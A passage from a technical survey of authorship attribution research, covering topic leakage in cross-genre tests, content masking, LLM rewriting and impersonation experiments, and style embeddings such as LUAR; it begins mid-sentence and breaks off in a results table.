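According to Wang, the accuracy of a simple probabilistic classifier (naive Bayes) using character trigrams fell from 100% to 44.6%. This suggests that the trigrams contained evidence of both author and fandom, and that the two roughly cancelled out, leaving accuracy near the 50% expected from guessing between two authors. A classifier that recognised only the fandom would have got every swapped story wrong. A support vector machine using the same kind of feature fell only from 98.9% to 67.4%, which illustrates Wang's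 point that sensitivity to topic depends on the method as well as the feature.

Bischoff and colleagues gave their programs 100,000 words by each author, but this did not prevent the collapse. Fan fiction is an extreme case, though, because names like "Harry" recur throughout a story and trigrams easily capture them.

They tried two remedies. One used rules to hide less common words. The other trained a network with two classifiers attached, one to identify the author and one to identify the fandom, and adjusted the shared part of the network to help the first and hinder the second. Either remedy cut the loss from swapping to less than 4 points. Wang notes that the smallest losses came from an easier version of the test, in which the training stories included a few examples of the reverse pairing. Even a few Holmes stories labelled as Dana's are enough for a program to learn that the fandom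 isn't a reliable guide to the author.

### Plays, novels and two kinds of Chinese

When a playwright turns to fiction, much more changes than the subject. In *Cross-Genre Authorship Verification Using Unmasking*, Kestemont, Luyckx and colleagues (2012) studied 23 plays and 11 prose works by Edward Bond, David Mamet, Harold Pinter, Sam Shepard and Arnold Wesker.

Their method, unmasking, addresses the problem that two books by one author can look very different for superficial reasons. A classifier could distinguish Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables* from another of his novels more than 98% of the time, but only a few words were responsible. Unmasking works as follows:

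1. Cut two texts into 500-word chunks and train a classifier to tell the chunks apart by their 250 most frequent words.
2. Remove the three words that point most strongly to each text, then train the classifier again. Repeat this for ten rounds.
3. Look at how fast accuracy falls. If it collapses, the texts differed in only a few words and probably share an author. If it stays high, they differ in many ways and probably don't.

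This seems well suited to changes of genre, since the early rounds should remove words typical of stage directions or narration. Wang gives the accuracies in the second column below. The third column gives the score for always answering "different authors", calculated from the list of works in the collection.

| Texts compared | Unmasking | Always "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Two prose works | 96% | 78% |
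| Two plays | 84% | 82% |
| A prose work and a play | 77% | 76% |

Unmasking did badly even when it compared plays with plays, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall from 96% to 77% came from changing genre. Plays are mostly dialogue, and a good playwright gives different characters different ways of speaking. The plays in the experiment were also shorter than many of the prose works, and unmasking is less reliable on short texts. The experiment does show that unmasking could not reliably connect these authors' plays to their prose.

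Attribution failed more severely for nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese. Wang reports that programs that counted function words or characters identified them well within either register, but performed close to chance when trained on classical texts and tested on vernacular ones. The two registers have different grammatical words. Classical Chinese often uses "zhi" where vernacular Chinese uses "de", so an author's habits with "zhi" can't appear in a text that uses "de" instead. These authors may have kept other habits, such as how they organised an argument, but the programs couldn't measure them.

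Wang describes an early pilot study in which one writer's literary criticism differed from his crime fiction, while crime fiction by different writers was similar. The largest differences between texts reflected register, and differences between authors were weaker.

### From writing to speech

The program could barely recognise the students when it had to match their speech to their writing, and more modern methods had similar trouble in PAN's 2023 competition. Teams had to decide whether two texts of different kinds had the same author. One system's overall score was 0.888 for pairs of an essay and an email but only 0.535 for pairs of an interview and an email. The first score is probably too high, because the organisers found that some of the essay and email material was also in the training data. Wang reports that another team had an AUC of only 0.53 on the official test.

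Some of the difficulty comes from the transcript. Punctuation habits, which worked well for identifying the *Guardian* writers, reflect the transcriber rather than the speaker. Transcription software, by contrast, makes mistakes that vary with the speaker, perhaps because of accent, and Wang cites evidence that these can make people easier to identify. A program that benefits from those mistakes is relying on transcription errors, not on the speaker's choice of words.

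Aggazzotti and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on written text can tell speakers apart in transcripts of conversations. According to Wang, they found "surprisingly good performance in certain settings", but the models did much worse as the researchers controlled the topic more strictly. Both texts in each comparison were speech, so the result shows that some of what a model learns from writing is useful for speech, but not that a person's speech resembles their writing.

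In a later study of 11,699 telephone calls, Aggazzotti and Smith (2025) made topic less useful for identifying speakers, and the AUC for simpler, interpretable features fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. Controlling for topic therefore does not always cause a large loss in speech, though the size of the loss depends on how strictly researchers do it.

Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested whether programs could match short podcast transcripts by speaker. They reported the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, which is 50% for guessing. For SentenceBERT, a general-purpose text embedding, the rate rose from 35% over mixed episodes to 46% when all the speech came from the same episode. Two large language models had lower same-episode error rates, 32% for Llama-3.3-70B and 35% for GPT-5-mini. They may have been better at detecting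 personal style, but they could also have used differences in role and subject, since a host asks the questions and a guest may spend an hour talking about a divorce or a new book.

### How topic leaks into a cross-topic test

Organisers normally call a test cross-topic if the texts have different topic labels, but two labels can cover very similar subjects. If Dana's known writing is labelled "baking" and the questioned text "desserts", a program can still match them by subject. This overlap, called topic leakage, lets a program pass a cross-topic test by recognising subjects.

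Sawatphol and colleagues (2024) built the model that Wang mentions, which reached an AUC of 0.95 on a supposedly cross-topic benchmark using only content words. Those words should be nearly useless if the topics truly differ. Audits of ordinary cross-topic splits have also found training and test topics with a similarity above 0.96, where the maximum is 1. In PAN's fan-fiction tasks, pairs of stories by one author were more similar in topic than pairs by different authors, even though the fandoms differed. For example, a writer who likes doomed romances might write them about both wizards and detectives.

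Sawatphol and colleagues rebuilt the test with fewer topics, chosen to be as unlike one another as possible. The ranking of models then varied less between random splits of the data. On the older tests, which model ranked first could depend on which similar topics happened to fall on both sides of a split. A model that uses topic can still rank consistently high, so the new benchmark, RAVEN, also tests directly for reliance on topic, as Tsaprazlis and colleagues note.

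The 0.95 reflects word choice as well as topic, because writers also choose between content words. Whatever the subject, one reviewer writes "movie" and another "film", or "superb" rather than "great". The crossed student texts provide some evidence of this. Using only content words on the long joined texts, Sapkota and colleagues identified the right student 62.7% of the time on unseen topics. Topic alone can't explain that result, because all the students had discussed the same six topics.

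Some of it could still be content in the broader sense. A devout student might mention God when discussing marriage, marijuana and the war, which would reveal a belief as much as a way of writing. Sawatphol's model probably benefited from overlapping subjects, recurring concerns and favourite words. Its score shows that the benchmark failed to make content words uninformative, but not how much each contributed.

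Topic leakage is also a reason for caution about PAN's best results. In 2021, the leading system reached an AUC of 0.99 on authors and fandoms it had never seen. The organisers later warned that such results might give the "false impression" that verification was nearly solved. All the stories came from one website and one broad genre, so even without leakage the score would be weak evidence that the system could match an email to a novel.

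### Large tests across genres

Recent benchmarks are much broader. *AuthBench* (2026) contains 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages and nine main genres, including social media, news, poetry and research papers. Given one document, a program must find another by the same author in a large pool. Wang reports that the best of 50 models ranked the true author in its top five only 25.8% of the time on a ten-language benchmark from 2026, which is almost certainly *AuthBench*.

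That is far better than chance if the pool is large, since five random picks from all 21,808 candidate documents in the test set would find a particular document about 0.02% of the time. But it is far below the near-perfect scores on fan fiction. Genre is one reason, and document length is another. Some documents in *AuthBench* are no longer than ten tokens (words or parts of words), and a message like "Thanks, see you there" is too short for anyone to identify its writer reliably by style.

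The HIATUS collections isolate genre better. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, commissioned them for a programme on identifying authors and protecting their privacy. In *Separating Style from Substance* (2024), Fincke and Boschee explain that one person's writing in several genres is hard to find on the web, so the collectors asked a group of authors to each write in at least two of five genres, one of which was board-game reviews. The collectors then added other people's writing from websites to give the programs a large pool to search.

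Researchers can use these texts to build one test in which the matching document shares the questioned text's genre and a harder one in which it doesn't. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025), by Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, used only the harder kind, so every correct match came from a different genre than the questioned text. If the questioned text is a board-game review, a program that relies on similar subjects or conventions will tend to choose a stranger's board-game review over the right author's writing in another genre. Dana's recipe is a small example of nearly the same problem.

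These texts were written for a research programme, and people may not write for one as they would for friends or colleagues. The students' answers to assigned questions had the same problem. Naturally occurring texts are more realistic, but researchers using them can rarely change the genre while keeping everything else about the author constant.

### Several styles for one author

Perhaps programs fail across genres because they represent each author with a single style. If Dana writes long sentences in reviews and fragments in chat, the average describes neither. Suppose her reviews score 8 on a measure of style and her chats score 2, for an average of 5, while Ben always scores about 4. A new chat by Dana that scores 2 is closer to Ben's average than to hers. A program that stored her two styles separately would match it exactly to her chat score.

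Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, tested this idea on 40,000 authors, with 10,000 each from Reddit, novels, email lists and Wikipedia. They converted every document into a style embedding. They then described each author $a$ by a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, called a Gaussian mixture model:

$$p(d\mid a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{a,k}\,\mathcal{N}(d;\mu_{a,k},\Sigma_{a,k})$$

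Here $d$ is a document's embedding and $K$ is the author's number of clusters. Each cluster has a centre $\mu_{a,k}$, a spread $\Sigma_{a,k}$ and a weight $\pi_{a,k}$, which is the share of the author's documents it accounts for. A document is likely to be Dana's if it lies near any of Dana's clusters. The researchers fitted the mixture to 50 documents per author and used another 25 to choose the number of clusters, from one to seven.

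One cluster was best for only 21% of authors, while two were best for 34% and 18% needed five or more. Allowing several clusters improved attribution with all six embeddings the researchers tried, so an author's writing seems to vary in ways that a single average doesn't capture.

It is less clear that each cluster is a style. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may partly reflect topics or communities, because no embedding removes topic perfectly. They point out that the mixture also helped with StyleDistance, which was trained to separate style from topic. That is reassuring, but StyleDistance was still wrong more than half the time in the STEB test that used decoys on the same subject.

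The number of clusters may also differ from the number of styles an author has, because a mixture model can need several bell-shaped clusters to describe one irregular cloud of points. The best number of clusters also varied with the embedding, which should not happen if it simply counted styles. For the novels, the researchers sampled 10,000 books for 10,000 authors. Several clusters within one book may separate dialogue from description, which is a real difference in writing but not quite what people mean by an author having several styles.

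Other results show more directly that context matters. Reddit users who posted in only a few communities were easy to recognise, while those who posted in many were much harder. On Wikipedia, the people whose encyclopedia articles were most recognisable were the least recognisable on the articles' discussion pages, so a strong personal style in one setting does not guarantee one in another. However, in 956 pairs of emails and replies, the replies showed no meaningful shift towards the original sender's style.

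Yadav and colleagues also tested whether their program could recognise authors in communities from which it had no examples of their writing. They used 2,669 Reddit users who had each posted in at least ten communities. When each person's posts were split at random, the true author was among the program's eight best guesses 75.1% of the time. When the questioned posts came only from unseen communities, this fell to 68.4%. The drop is surprisingly small, given that a new community usually brings a new topic, audience and local customs.

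This result suggests that people don't have a separate style for each setting, since known writing from one community would then be little use in another. The Reddit users seem to have kept many of their habits across communities, or to have had a few styles that each served several communities. However, they were still writing Reddit posts, and the program had learned from several of their other communities. The students' blogs and emails were similar in the same way, and their interviews became fully recognisable only when the known writing included another kind of speech.

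## What is lost when content is hidden or reworded

If style is separate from content, authors should stay recognisable when their subject words are hidden, and become hard to recognise when their text is reworded without changing its message. If style and content are inseparable, hiding subject words should destroy much of the evidence of authorship, and some evidence should survive rewording because the message does.

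These tests are most reliable when blanking out words hides only content and rewriting the text changes only style. Real tools are less precise, so much of the debate is about what else they remove.

### Two ways to hide the subject

Stamatatos introduced text distortion in 2017. It keeps a chosen number of the most frequent English words and replaces every other word with an asterisk. Halvani and Graner (2020), in *POSNoise*, proposed choosing words by grammar instead. Their program keeps punctuation, function words and phrases such as "in contrast", and turns most other words into a symbol for their part of speech. This is one of their example sentences:

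| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Therefore we add another operator to erase this function. |
| Text distortion, keeping 170 words | `* we * another * to * this *.` |
| POSNoise | `Therefore we Ø another # to Ø this #.` |

Text distortion and POSNoise both hide "operator" and "function". Text distortion also hides "Therefore", although a writer could open a sentence with that word on any subject. POSNoise keeps "Therefore", and marks nouns with # and verbs with Ø.

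Lengthening the list of words that text distortion keeps would preserve "Therefore", but it would also preserve topic-related words like "system" and "data". When Halvani and Graner lengthened the list, programs generally became better both at verifying authors and at sorting texts by topic. A higher verification score therefore doesn't show that a mask has hidden the topic.

Even strict masking leaves some information about the topic. A classifier using only function words sorted BBC articles into five subject categories with 70% accuracy, compared with about 20% for guessing. This fits Grieve's argument that common words reflect a text's purpose.

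### Masking with simpler methods

Stamatatos found that text distortion raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1% when the topic changed, and from 39.4% to 58.9% when the genre changed. When the topic stayed the same, accuracy fell. The separation view predicts this pattern, since topic words help a program when the topic stays the same but cause errors when the topic changes.

Sundararajan and Woodard (2018), in *What constitutes "style" in authorship attribution?*, tested how different kinds of words affect attribution by replacing one part of speech at a time with a placeholder, in posts by 674 IMDb users and articles by 13 *Guardian* writers. Their program modeled which characters tend to follow which in each author's writing, then attributed each test text to the author whose model predicted it best.

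| Words hidden | IMDb | *Guardian*, new topic | *Guardian*, opinion articles to book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| All proper nouns | 58.4% | 80.3% | 82.5% |
| All common nouns | 50.5% | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| Only topical common nouns | 62.3% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| All verbs | 63.0% | 67.3% | 74.6% |

Hiding names lowered the program's score by six points on IMDb but raised it by ten or more on the *Guardian* articles. Names in the *Guardian* articles probably led to wrong attributions in the same way that the word "marijuana" did in the students' texts.

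The effect of hiding common nouns is less clear. Hiding all of them made little difference to the *Guardian* results, while hiding only the topical ones helped slightly. Sundararajan and Woodard identified the topical nouns with a topic model, a program that looks for groups of words that tend to occur together. The nouns left unhidden included "point", "moment" and "fact", and they conclude that some common nouns belong to an author's style.

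The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The results reported for topical words come from whichever settings performed best. The percentages for book reviews are also multiples of 1/63, which suggests that the test used 63 reviews and that the difference between 71.4% and 73.0% is a single review. The gain from hiding names is more convincing, at eight reviews.

Sundararajan and Woodard also tried removing every word. They built a grammar for each author, as Raghavan and colleagues had done, but kept only the rules for sentence structure. These grammars identified the right author for 27.7% of IMDb texts, 24.1% of *Guardian* articles on new topics and 33.3% of book reviews. The character model scored between 65% and 70% on the same tasks. The syntactic model did worse on all three tasks in the paper, not on three of four as Wang's survey states.

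Adding words to the grammar raised its score on the first two tasks but lowered it on book reviews, from 33.3% to 28.6%. Sundararajan and Woodard take this as a sign that pure syntax may help across genres, though the drop amounts to only three reviews. The low scores may also be due more to this kind of model than to grammar. In Altakrori and colleagues' experiments on *Guardian* articles, simple sequences of part-of-speech labels identified the right author 71% of the time when the topic changed.

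### A grammar model that needs the mask

Nini's theory, that each person has a personal stock of ready-made phrases and patterns, suggests another way to use masked text. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, built a verifier called LambdaG on it. To check whether Dana wrote a questioned text, the program works as follows:

1. Apply POSNoise to all the texts.
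2. Train a model on Dana's known writing to estimate how likely each word or symbol is, given up to nine before it.
3. Train 100 reference models in the same way, each on an equal number of random sentences by other people.
4. Score each word or symbol $t$ in the questioned text by comparing Dana's model $G_D$ with the reference models $G_j$, and add up the scores.

$$\lambda(t)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\log\frac{P(t\mid\text{preceding};G_D)}{P(t\mid\text{preceding};G_j)}$$

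If Dana follows "rather" with "than" 90% of the time, and the figure is 45% in every reference model, each "rather than" adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the score in Dana's favour. An analyst can trace the final score back to particular phrases, which is useful in court.

Masking raised LambdaG's accuracy on all 12 collections, by between 0.5 and 8.0 percentage points. It more likely helps by pooling evidence than by removing misleading topics, because the smallest gain came on the one collection built so that the topics differed. The mask turns both "rather than flour" and "rather than roses" into "rather than #", so they count as two examples of one habit instead of as two different sequences. The grammatical labels contributed little, since replacing them with asterisks changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction.

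The same mask often lowers accuracy with other methods. Halvani and Graner applied POSNoise to seven collections and six verification methods, none of them a neural network, and accuracy was lower than on the original text in more than half of the 42 comparisons. The two methods that count frequent words improved in 11 of 14 comparisons, while the four that use character sequences improved in no more than 6 of 28. Character-based methods probably lose more because, in the original text, they can use the spelling and endings of the words that POSNoise hides.

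### Masking with neural networks

Zhu and Jurgens (2021), in *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary*, trained networks to decide whether two Amazon reviews of up to 100 tokens had the same author. Half of the pairs came from different product categories, such as books and electronics. They reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a program misses same-author pairs or wrongly accepts different-author ones. These are the results for their best network, based on RoBERTa:

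| What the network could see | F1 |
|---|---|
| The full review | 0.831 |
| Function words and punctuation, with content words masked | 0.786 |
| Content words, with function words masked | 0.795 |
| All the words in random order | 0.781 |

Masking the content words removed about half of each review but lowered the score by less than 0.05 points, so most of the evidence of authorship must be available without them. But content words alone did slightly better than function words alone. The two kinds of word evidently supply overlapping evidence, since either kind is nearly enough by itself.

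On the same masked reviews, a similar network based on BERT improved slightly, from 0.768 to 0.775, while the other network got worse. Zhu and Jurgens suspect that the general gap between the two networks comes from how they split words into pieces.

Nini and colleagues tested LUAR, a network trained to place texts by the same author close together, with and without POSNoise masking. Masking lowered its accuracy on 10 of the 12 collections. The largest fall was on news articles, from 81.2% to 58.3%. On the collection with different topics, masking raised accuracy from 61.4% to 68.0%, probably because LUAR had been using the subject matter of the full text.

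LUAR was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had been trained on huge quantities of ordinary text before Nini and colleagues gave it some further training on masked text. Part of its loss may therefore come from unfamiliar symbols rather than missing information. Zhu and Jurgens partly avoided this problem by using a placeholder that was already part of BERT and RoBERTa's original training.

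Another option is to hide words only during training. Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, masked content words at random to discourage their network from depending on them. A later comparison of seven embeddings in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that this is enough. On PAN's 2023 and 2024 Reddit tasks, one of Kim and colleagues' two networks came first each year when the organisers did not control for topic. Where topic helped least, their networks took the bottom two places in both years. Masking may still have helped them, because they also differ from the other embeddings in many other ways, including the languages they were trained on.

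Researchers can also leave the text intact and change the training examples. The method in *Separating Style from Substance* selects examples in which topic is a poor guide to authorship, and controls how it presents them to the network. It improved attribution across genres by a relative 62.7%, which would raise an accuracy of 20% to about 33%. This suggests that a network can learn to rely less on topic without losing access to an author's vocabulary.

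### Why the results don't yet fit together

The experiments differ in too many ways to show that masking helps simple methods and harms neural networks. Sundararajan and Woodard's large gains came from hiding names, in tests where the topic or genre changed. LUAR's losses came from hiding nearly all content words, mostly in tests where topic could still help identify the author. LUAR's one clear gain came when the topics differed, which is also when text distortion helped.

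There are also exceptions to any simple rule. LambdaG gained accuracy even on collections with related topics, character-based methods often lost accuracy although they are not neural, and BERT, a neural network, gained accuracy. To separate the effects of model and mask, researchers would have to test every model with every mask on the same texts, within and across topics. They would also have to train each network on masked text from the start, which requires far more text than most authorship collections contain.

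### Masks hide style too

Choosing between "film" and "movie" is a matter of style, but text distortion can replace both with an asterisk, and POSNoise replaces both with #. Válek and Hajič (2023), in *Problems of Authorship Classification*, acknowledge that masking narrows the definition of style by excluding such choices. They accept this in order to hide a novel's characters and setting.

Hiding content reduces attribution accuracy more when passages are short. In a test on 30 Czech books by six authors, Válek and Hajič replaced content words with part-of-speech labels and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. Accuracy fell only from 99% to 96% on passages of about 1,000 tokens, but from 87% to 62% on passages of about 50. Because the training and test passages came from the same books, some of the lost clues were words specific to a particular story. Hiding only names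 lowered accuracy on the short passages by just one point, though, so most of the loss must have come from other words.

Zhu and Jurgens's result for content words also supports the objection, but it is hard to say how strongly, because a reviewer might be recognisable either by a fondness for "superb" or by a habit of reviewing camera lenses. The students who all discussed the same six topics provide better evidence, because content words still identified many of them on a topic the program hadn't seen. Masks therefore do delete some style, as the objection says, so a fall in accuracy after masking doesn't prove that a program had been relying on topic.

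Success after masking does not prove that only the author's style remains. Válek and Hajič applied the same mask to 210 books by 23 authors. A program trained on other passages from the same books attributed long passages correctly 96% of the time. When they held back whole books from training, its accuracy on those books ranged from 77% to 92%, depending on which ones they held back. The masked passages evidently still contained traces of the individual book, perhaps because the grammar still reveals a first-person narrator or a lot of dialogue.

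### Rewriting by an AI assistant

Rewording allows the opposite test, because it keeps the subject and changes the wording. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to rewrite texts for clarity and professionalism. They then checked whether two programs trained on each author's original writing could still identify the author. One program counted characters and words, and the other was LUAR.

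| Texts | Guessing | Counts, before and after | LUAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, 50 authors | 2% | 81.0%, 42.5% | 81.5%, 15.0% |
| Enron emails, 20 authors | 5% | 93.8%, 65.1% | 71.3%, 18.8% |
| Reuters news, 25 authors | 4% | 91.0%, 81.0% | 71.0%, 70.0% |

The blog results are strong evidence that LUAR relies mostly on wording there. Larger commercial assistants had a similar effect, with losses of about 60 points, and asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice did not prevent most of the loss. Even an ordinary grammar corrector lowered LUAR's score by 15 points, which fits the earlier finding that people's mistakes help to identify them.

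On the Reuters articles, LUAR lost only one point, which was not statistically significant. Each journalist covers a fixed beat, so an article about oil prices keeps its topic after rewriting, and that topic still points to the same journalist. The rewriting did remove evidence of style, since the program that counted characters and words lost ten points and attribution by function words also became much less accurate. LUAR apparently did not need that evidence because the topic was enough. News agency prose is also already fairly clear and professional, so the assistant may have changed less of it.

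Some evidence of authorship also survived in the blogs, since 15% is well above the 2% expected from guessing. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified all of them when it could combine eight original posts, but only about half when the posts were rewritten. Adding more rewritten posts barely helped. The experiment can't show whether the surviving evidence was a favourite subject or a writing habit that the assistant had left unchanged.

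Rewriting may also have changed the meaning. Malik and Awan found that the originals and rewrites had similar meanings, but a professional version of a blog post can easily lose a joke or an expression of doubt. Linguists treat "going" and "goin'" as the same content because they mean the same thing, and many of these rewrites would not meet that strict standard.

### Rewriting in someone else's style

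If a language model can remove a writer's style, perhaps it can also add another's. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) asked GPT-4o to rewrite a text in the style of various target authors. They used one source text each for emails, text messages and tweets. Because all imitations of the same kind had the same source, differences in content could not explain why one was more convincing than another.

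GPT-4o's imitations generally did not pass authorship verifiers, including LambdaG and LUAR. Some verifiers rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine writing by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to GPT-4o's more varied and less predictable vocabulary, so the model seems to have left its own style on the text. They tested only simple prompting of this 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

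A murder case shows why imitating someone's writing style is difficult. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife, Debbie, and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists found that she used them in a different grammatical role than he did. Her habit combined punctuation with sentence structure, so counting semicolons alone would have missed the difference.

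### Attribution by one-shot style transfer

Researchers also use paraphrases to test style embeddings, and train networks to reverse them. Miralles-González and colleagues instead use them to identify authors directly, without training on any texts labelled by author. To compare a questioned text with one of Dana's known texts, their method works as follows:

1. Ask a language model to rewrite both texts in a neutral style.
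2. Show a language model the neutral and original versions of Dana's text, as an example of how to restore a style.
3. Show it the neutral version of the questioned text.
4. Measure how well it predicts the actual wording of the questioned text.

If $t_1$ is Dana's text, $t_2$ is the questioned text and $N$ stands for the neutral rewrite, the score is:

$$\text{score}(t_2\mid t_1)=\log P\big(t_2\mid N(t_2),\,t_1,\,N(t_1)\big)$$

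The program averages this over the tokens of $t_2$. Suppose the questioned text contains "the oven which I bought". The neutral version mentions an oven, so "oven" should be easy to predict whether the example is by Dana or Ben. But if the model gives "which" a probability of 0.5 after Dana's example and 0.2 after Ben's, that word favours Dana by $\log(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.92. The program repeats the comparison for each candidate's known texts and chooses the candidate with the highest average.

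Using an 8-billion-parameter language model, the method identified the right author in 70.5% of cases on PAN's 2018 fan-fiction task, where the fandom changed between texts. STAR, the best of seven style embeddings, scored 62.7%. This supports the idea that authors leave recognisable traces in how they turn a message into text.

Topic still affects the method, however. With a larger model, the verification version had an F1 on the 2024 Reddit tasks of 84.4% without topic control and 68.7% on the task where topic helped least. On that harder task, it still beat the best embedding, which scored 65.0%. The verification version also compares each score with scores for other texts from the same source, and an investigator may not have such texts.

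Miralles-González and colleagues doubt that a truly neutral style exists, and defend the neutral rewrite only because it works. Asking for an ordinary paraphrase worked about as well, while asking for Shakespearean style worked less well. They also consider it an open question whether style and content can be separated. Their score can't settle this, because it counts anything missing from the neutral version as style. Suppose Dana writes that a loaf is "rather burnt" and the neutral version says "burnt". An example full of understatement will make "rather" easier to predict, so the word will count as style, even though it may also change the meaning by describing a less burnt loaf.

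## Whether trained style embeddings encode style without content

Researchers train a style embedding by giving a network texts labelled by author, and the network learns whatever features help tell those authors apart. These can be features of style, such as frequent semicolons, or of content, such as frequent mentions of action films. The amount of content in an embedding therefore depends largely on which texts the researchers compare during training.

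### Training on author labels

Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, trained LUAR with a standard method, contrastive learning. The network turns each text into a vector, and training moves the vectors for one author's texts closer together and those for different authors' texts further apart. Suppose two texts by the same author have vectors $r_i$ and $r_j$, scaled to length 1. In a common version of the method, they contribute this amount to the loss, the number that training reduces:

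$$L_{ij}=-\log\frac{\exp(r_i\cdot r_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(r_i\cdot r_k/\tau)}$$

The product $r_i\cdot r_j$ measures how similar the two vectors are. The sum covers all the other texts in the batch, and the constant $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter.

A batch might contain two film reviews by Dana, a recipe by Ben and a gardening post by Fay. If all the similarities start at 0.5, the loss for Dana's pair is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. If training then raises the similarity between Dana's reviews to 0.8 and lowers their similarity to the other texts to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.47 with $\tau=0.5$. The loss would be the same whether the network achieved this by detecting Dana's frequent use of "which" or by detecting the word "stunt".

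Subject matter is often an easier clue to authorship than style, because two people chosen at random usually write about different things. Nini and colleagues note that one version of LUAR was trained on over 300 million Reddit comments by a million users. Among that many users, subject matter can rarely identify one person, but it can still rule out most of the others.

LUAR has clearly learned more than which Reddit users like which subjects. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that it could match bloggers with an AUC of 0.76 from one post and 0.96 from five, although it had trained only on Reddit. A simple comparison of vocabulary scored 0.54. This suggests shared subject words explain little of LUAR's success, though a network can also recognise related subjects that share few words.

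LUAR identifies authors less accurately in kinds of writing it was not trained on. In *Layered Insights* (2025), it found the right Amazon reviewer among its first eight results 84.8% of the time after training on Reddit and Amazon, but 53.5% after training on Reddit and fan fiction. For Reddit users, the figure was 60.6% after training on Reddit and Amazon and 20.4% after training on Amazon and fan fiction. Some of what LUAR learns must therefore be specific to one kind of writing, either its subjects or its stylistic habits.

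### Comparing people in the same conversation

A simple way to make subject matter less useful for telling authors apart is to train on different-author examples that share it. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, did this with posts from 100 Reddit communities. Each training example had an anchor post, another post by the same author, and a post by somebody else. They kept the first two posts the same across three versions of the training data and drew the third at random, from the anchor's community, or from the anchor's conversation.

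Unlike content masking, this method leaves every word visible, so the network can still learn from a choice such as "film" or "movie".

This table shows the AUC of each network when the different-author pairs in the test came from each source:

| Source of different-author pairs in training | Tested on random pairs | Same community | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No author training | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
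| Random | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same community | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The uncontrolled network's score fell from 0.79 to 0.58, which erased almost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The same-author pairs were identical in all three tests, so the drop must come from the different-author pairs becoming harder to reject. Training on conversations lowered the score by 0.08 on random pairs but raised it by 0.11 on pairs from the same conversation.

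The network could also have achieved this gain by learning that a shared subject is a sign of different authors. In the conversation training, both texts in every different-author pair came from the same conversation, compared with only 27% of same-author pairs. But learning this should have made the network worse on random pairs, and it did slightly better on those than on pairs from the same conversation.

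The control is still imperfect. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one message in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another mentions "my wife", the same person is unlikely to have written both. A network can use this information about the writers' lives as easily as a punctuation habit to tell them apart.

### Choosing between style and content

Wegmann and colleagues also tested whether an embedding would match sentences by style when the alternative matched in content. Suppose the anchor sentence is "gotta run, bread's burning!!" and the embedding compares it with two others. "I have to leave because the bread is burning" has the same content in a different style, while "anyone seen my keys??" has a similar style but different content. The embedding passes if it places the anchor closer to the message about keys.

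A network passes this test when it places an anchor text closer to a text in the same style than to one with the same content. RoBERTa without author training passed only 5% of the time. Author training without content control raised this to 24%, and using conversations to control for content raised it to 42%. These author-trained networks learned from three posts at a time, which worked better on this test than learning from pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best network usually placed the anchor closer to the text with the same content.

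This result is less bad than it sounds, because the wrong answer usually shares most of its words with the anchor. When the only difference in style is between "can't" and "cannot", the wrong answer is nearly identical to the anchor. The best network passed 4% of these cases and 69% of those about formality. A low score therefore shows that content outweighed style in that comparison, but not that the embedding contained little style.

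A higher score isn't always better, since an embedding that produced random numbers would pass half the time. Wegmann and colleagues therefore recommend considering the result alongside other tests. On an easier version of the test, in which content couldn't help or mislead, the author-trained networks scored 71% to 73%, below untrained RoBERTa's 80%. Many of the questions they got wrong were ambiguous, but the networks may also have lost some information about style. Training on authors does little to preserve stylistic distinctions that don't help identify them.

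When Wegmann and colleagues grouped posts by their vectors, posts in the same group shared some obvious features. In one group, 97% of posts lacked a final punctuation mark, compared with 37% elsewhere. In another, 90% used a curly apostrophe, which almost no other posts did. These features have little to do with a post's subject. But the shape of an apostrophe often depends on the writer's phone or software, so removing content from an embedding doesn't guarantee that what remains is the writer's choice.

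### Early tests of LUAR

Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, tested the LUAR method in three ways, first by masking content words during training. Even when this hid nearly half of the words, the networks usually became only slightly worse at finding authors in ordinary text. So a network can learn to recognise authors with little access to content words, but the masking test doesn't show how much an ordinary LUAR model relies on them.

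For the second test, they paraphrased the questioned texts automatically and checked whether LUAR could still find the author's other writing. They compared LUAR with SentenceBERT, which mainly represents meaning. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct text ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.

| Texts | LUAR, before and after | SentenceBERT, before and after |
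|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0.325, 0.139 | 0.203, 0.167 |
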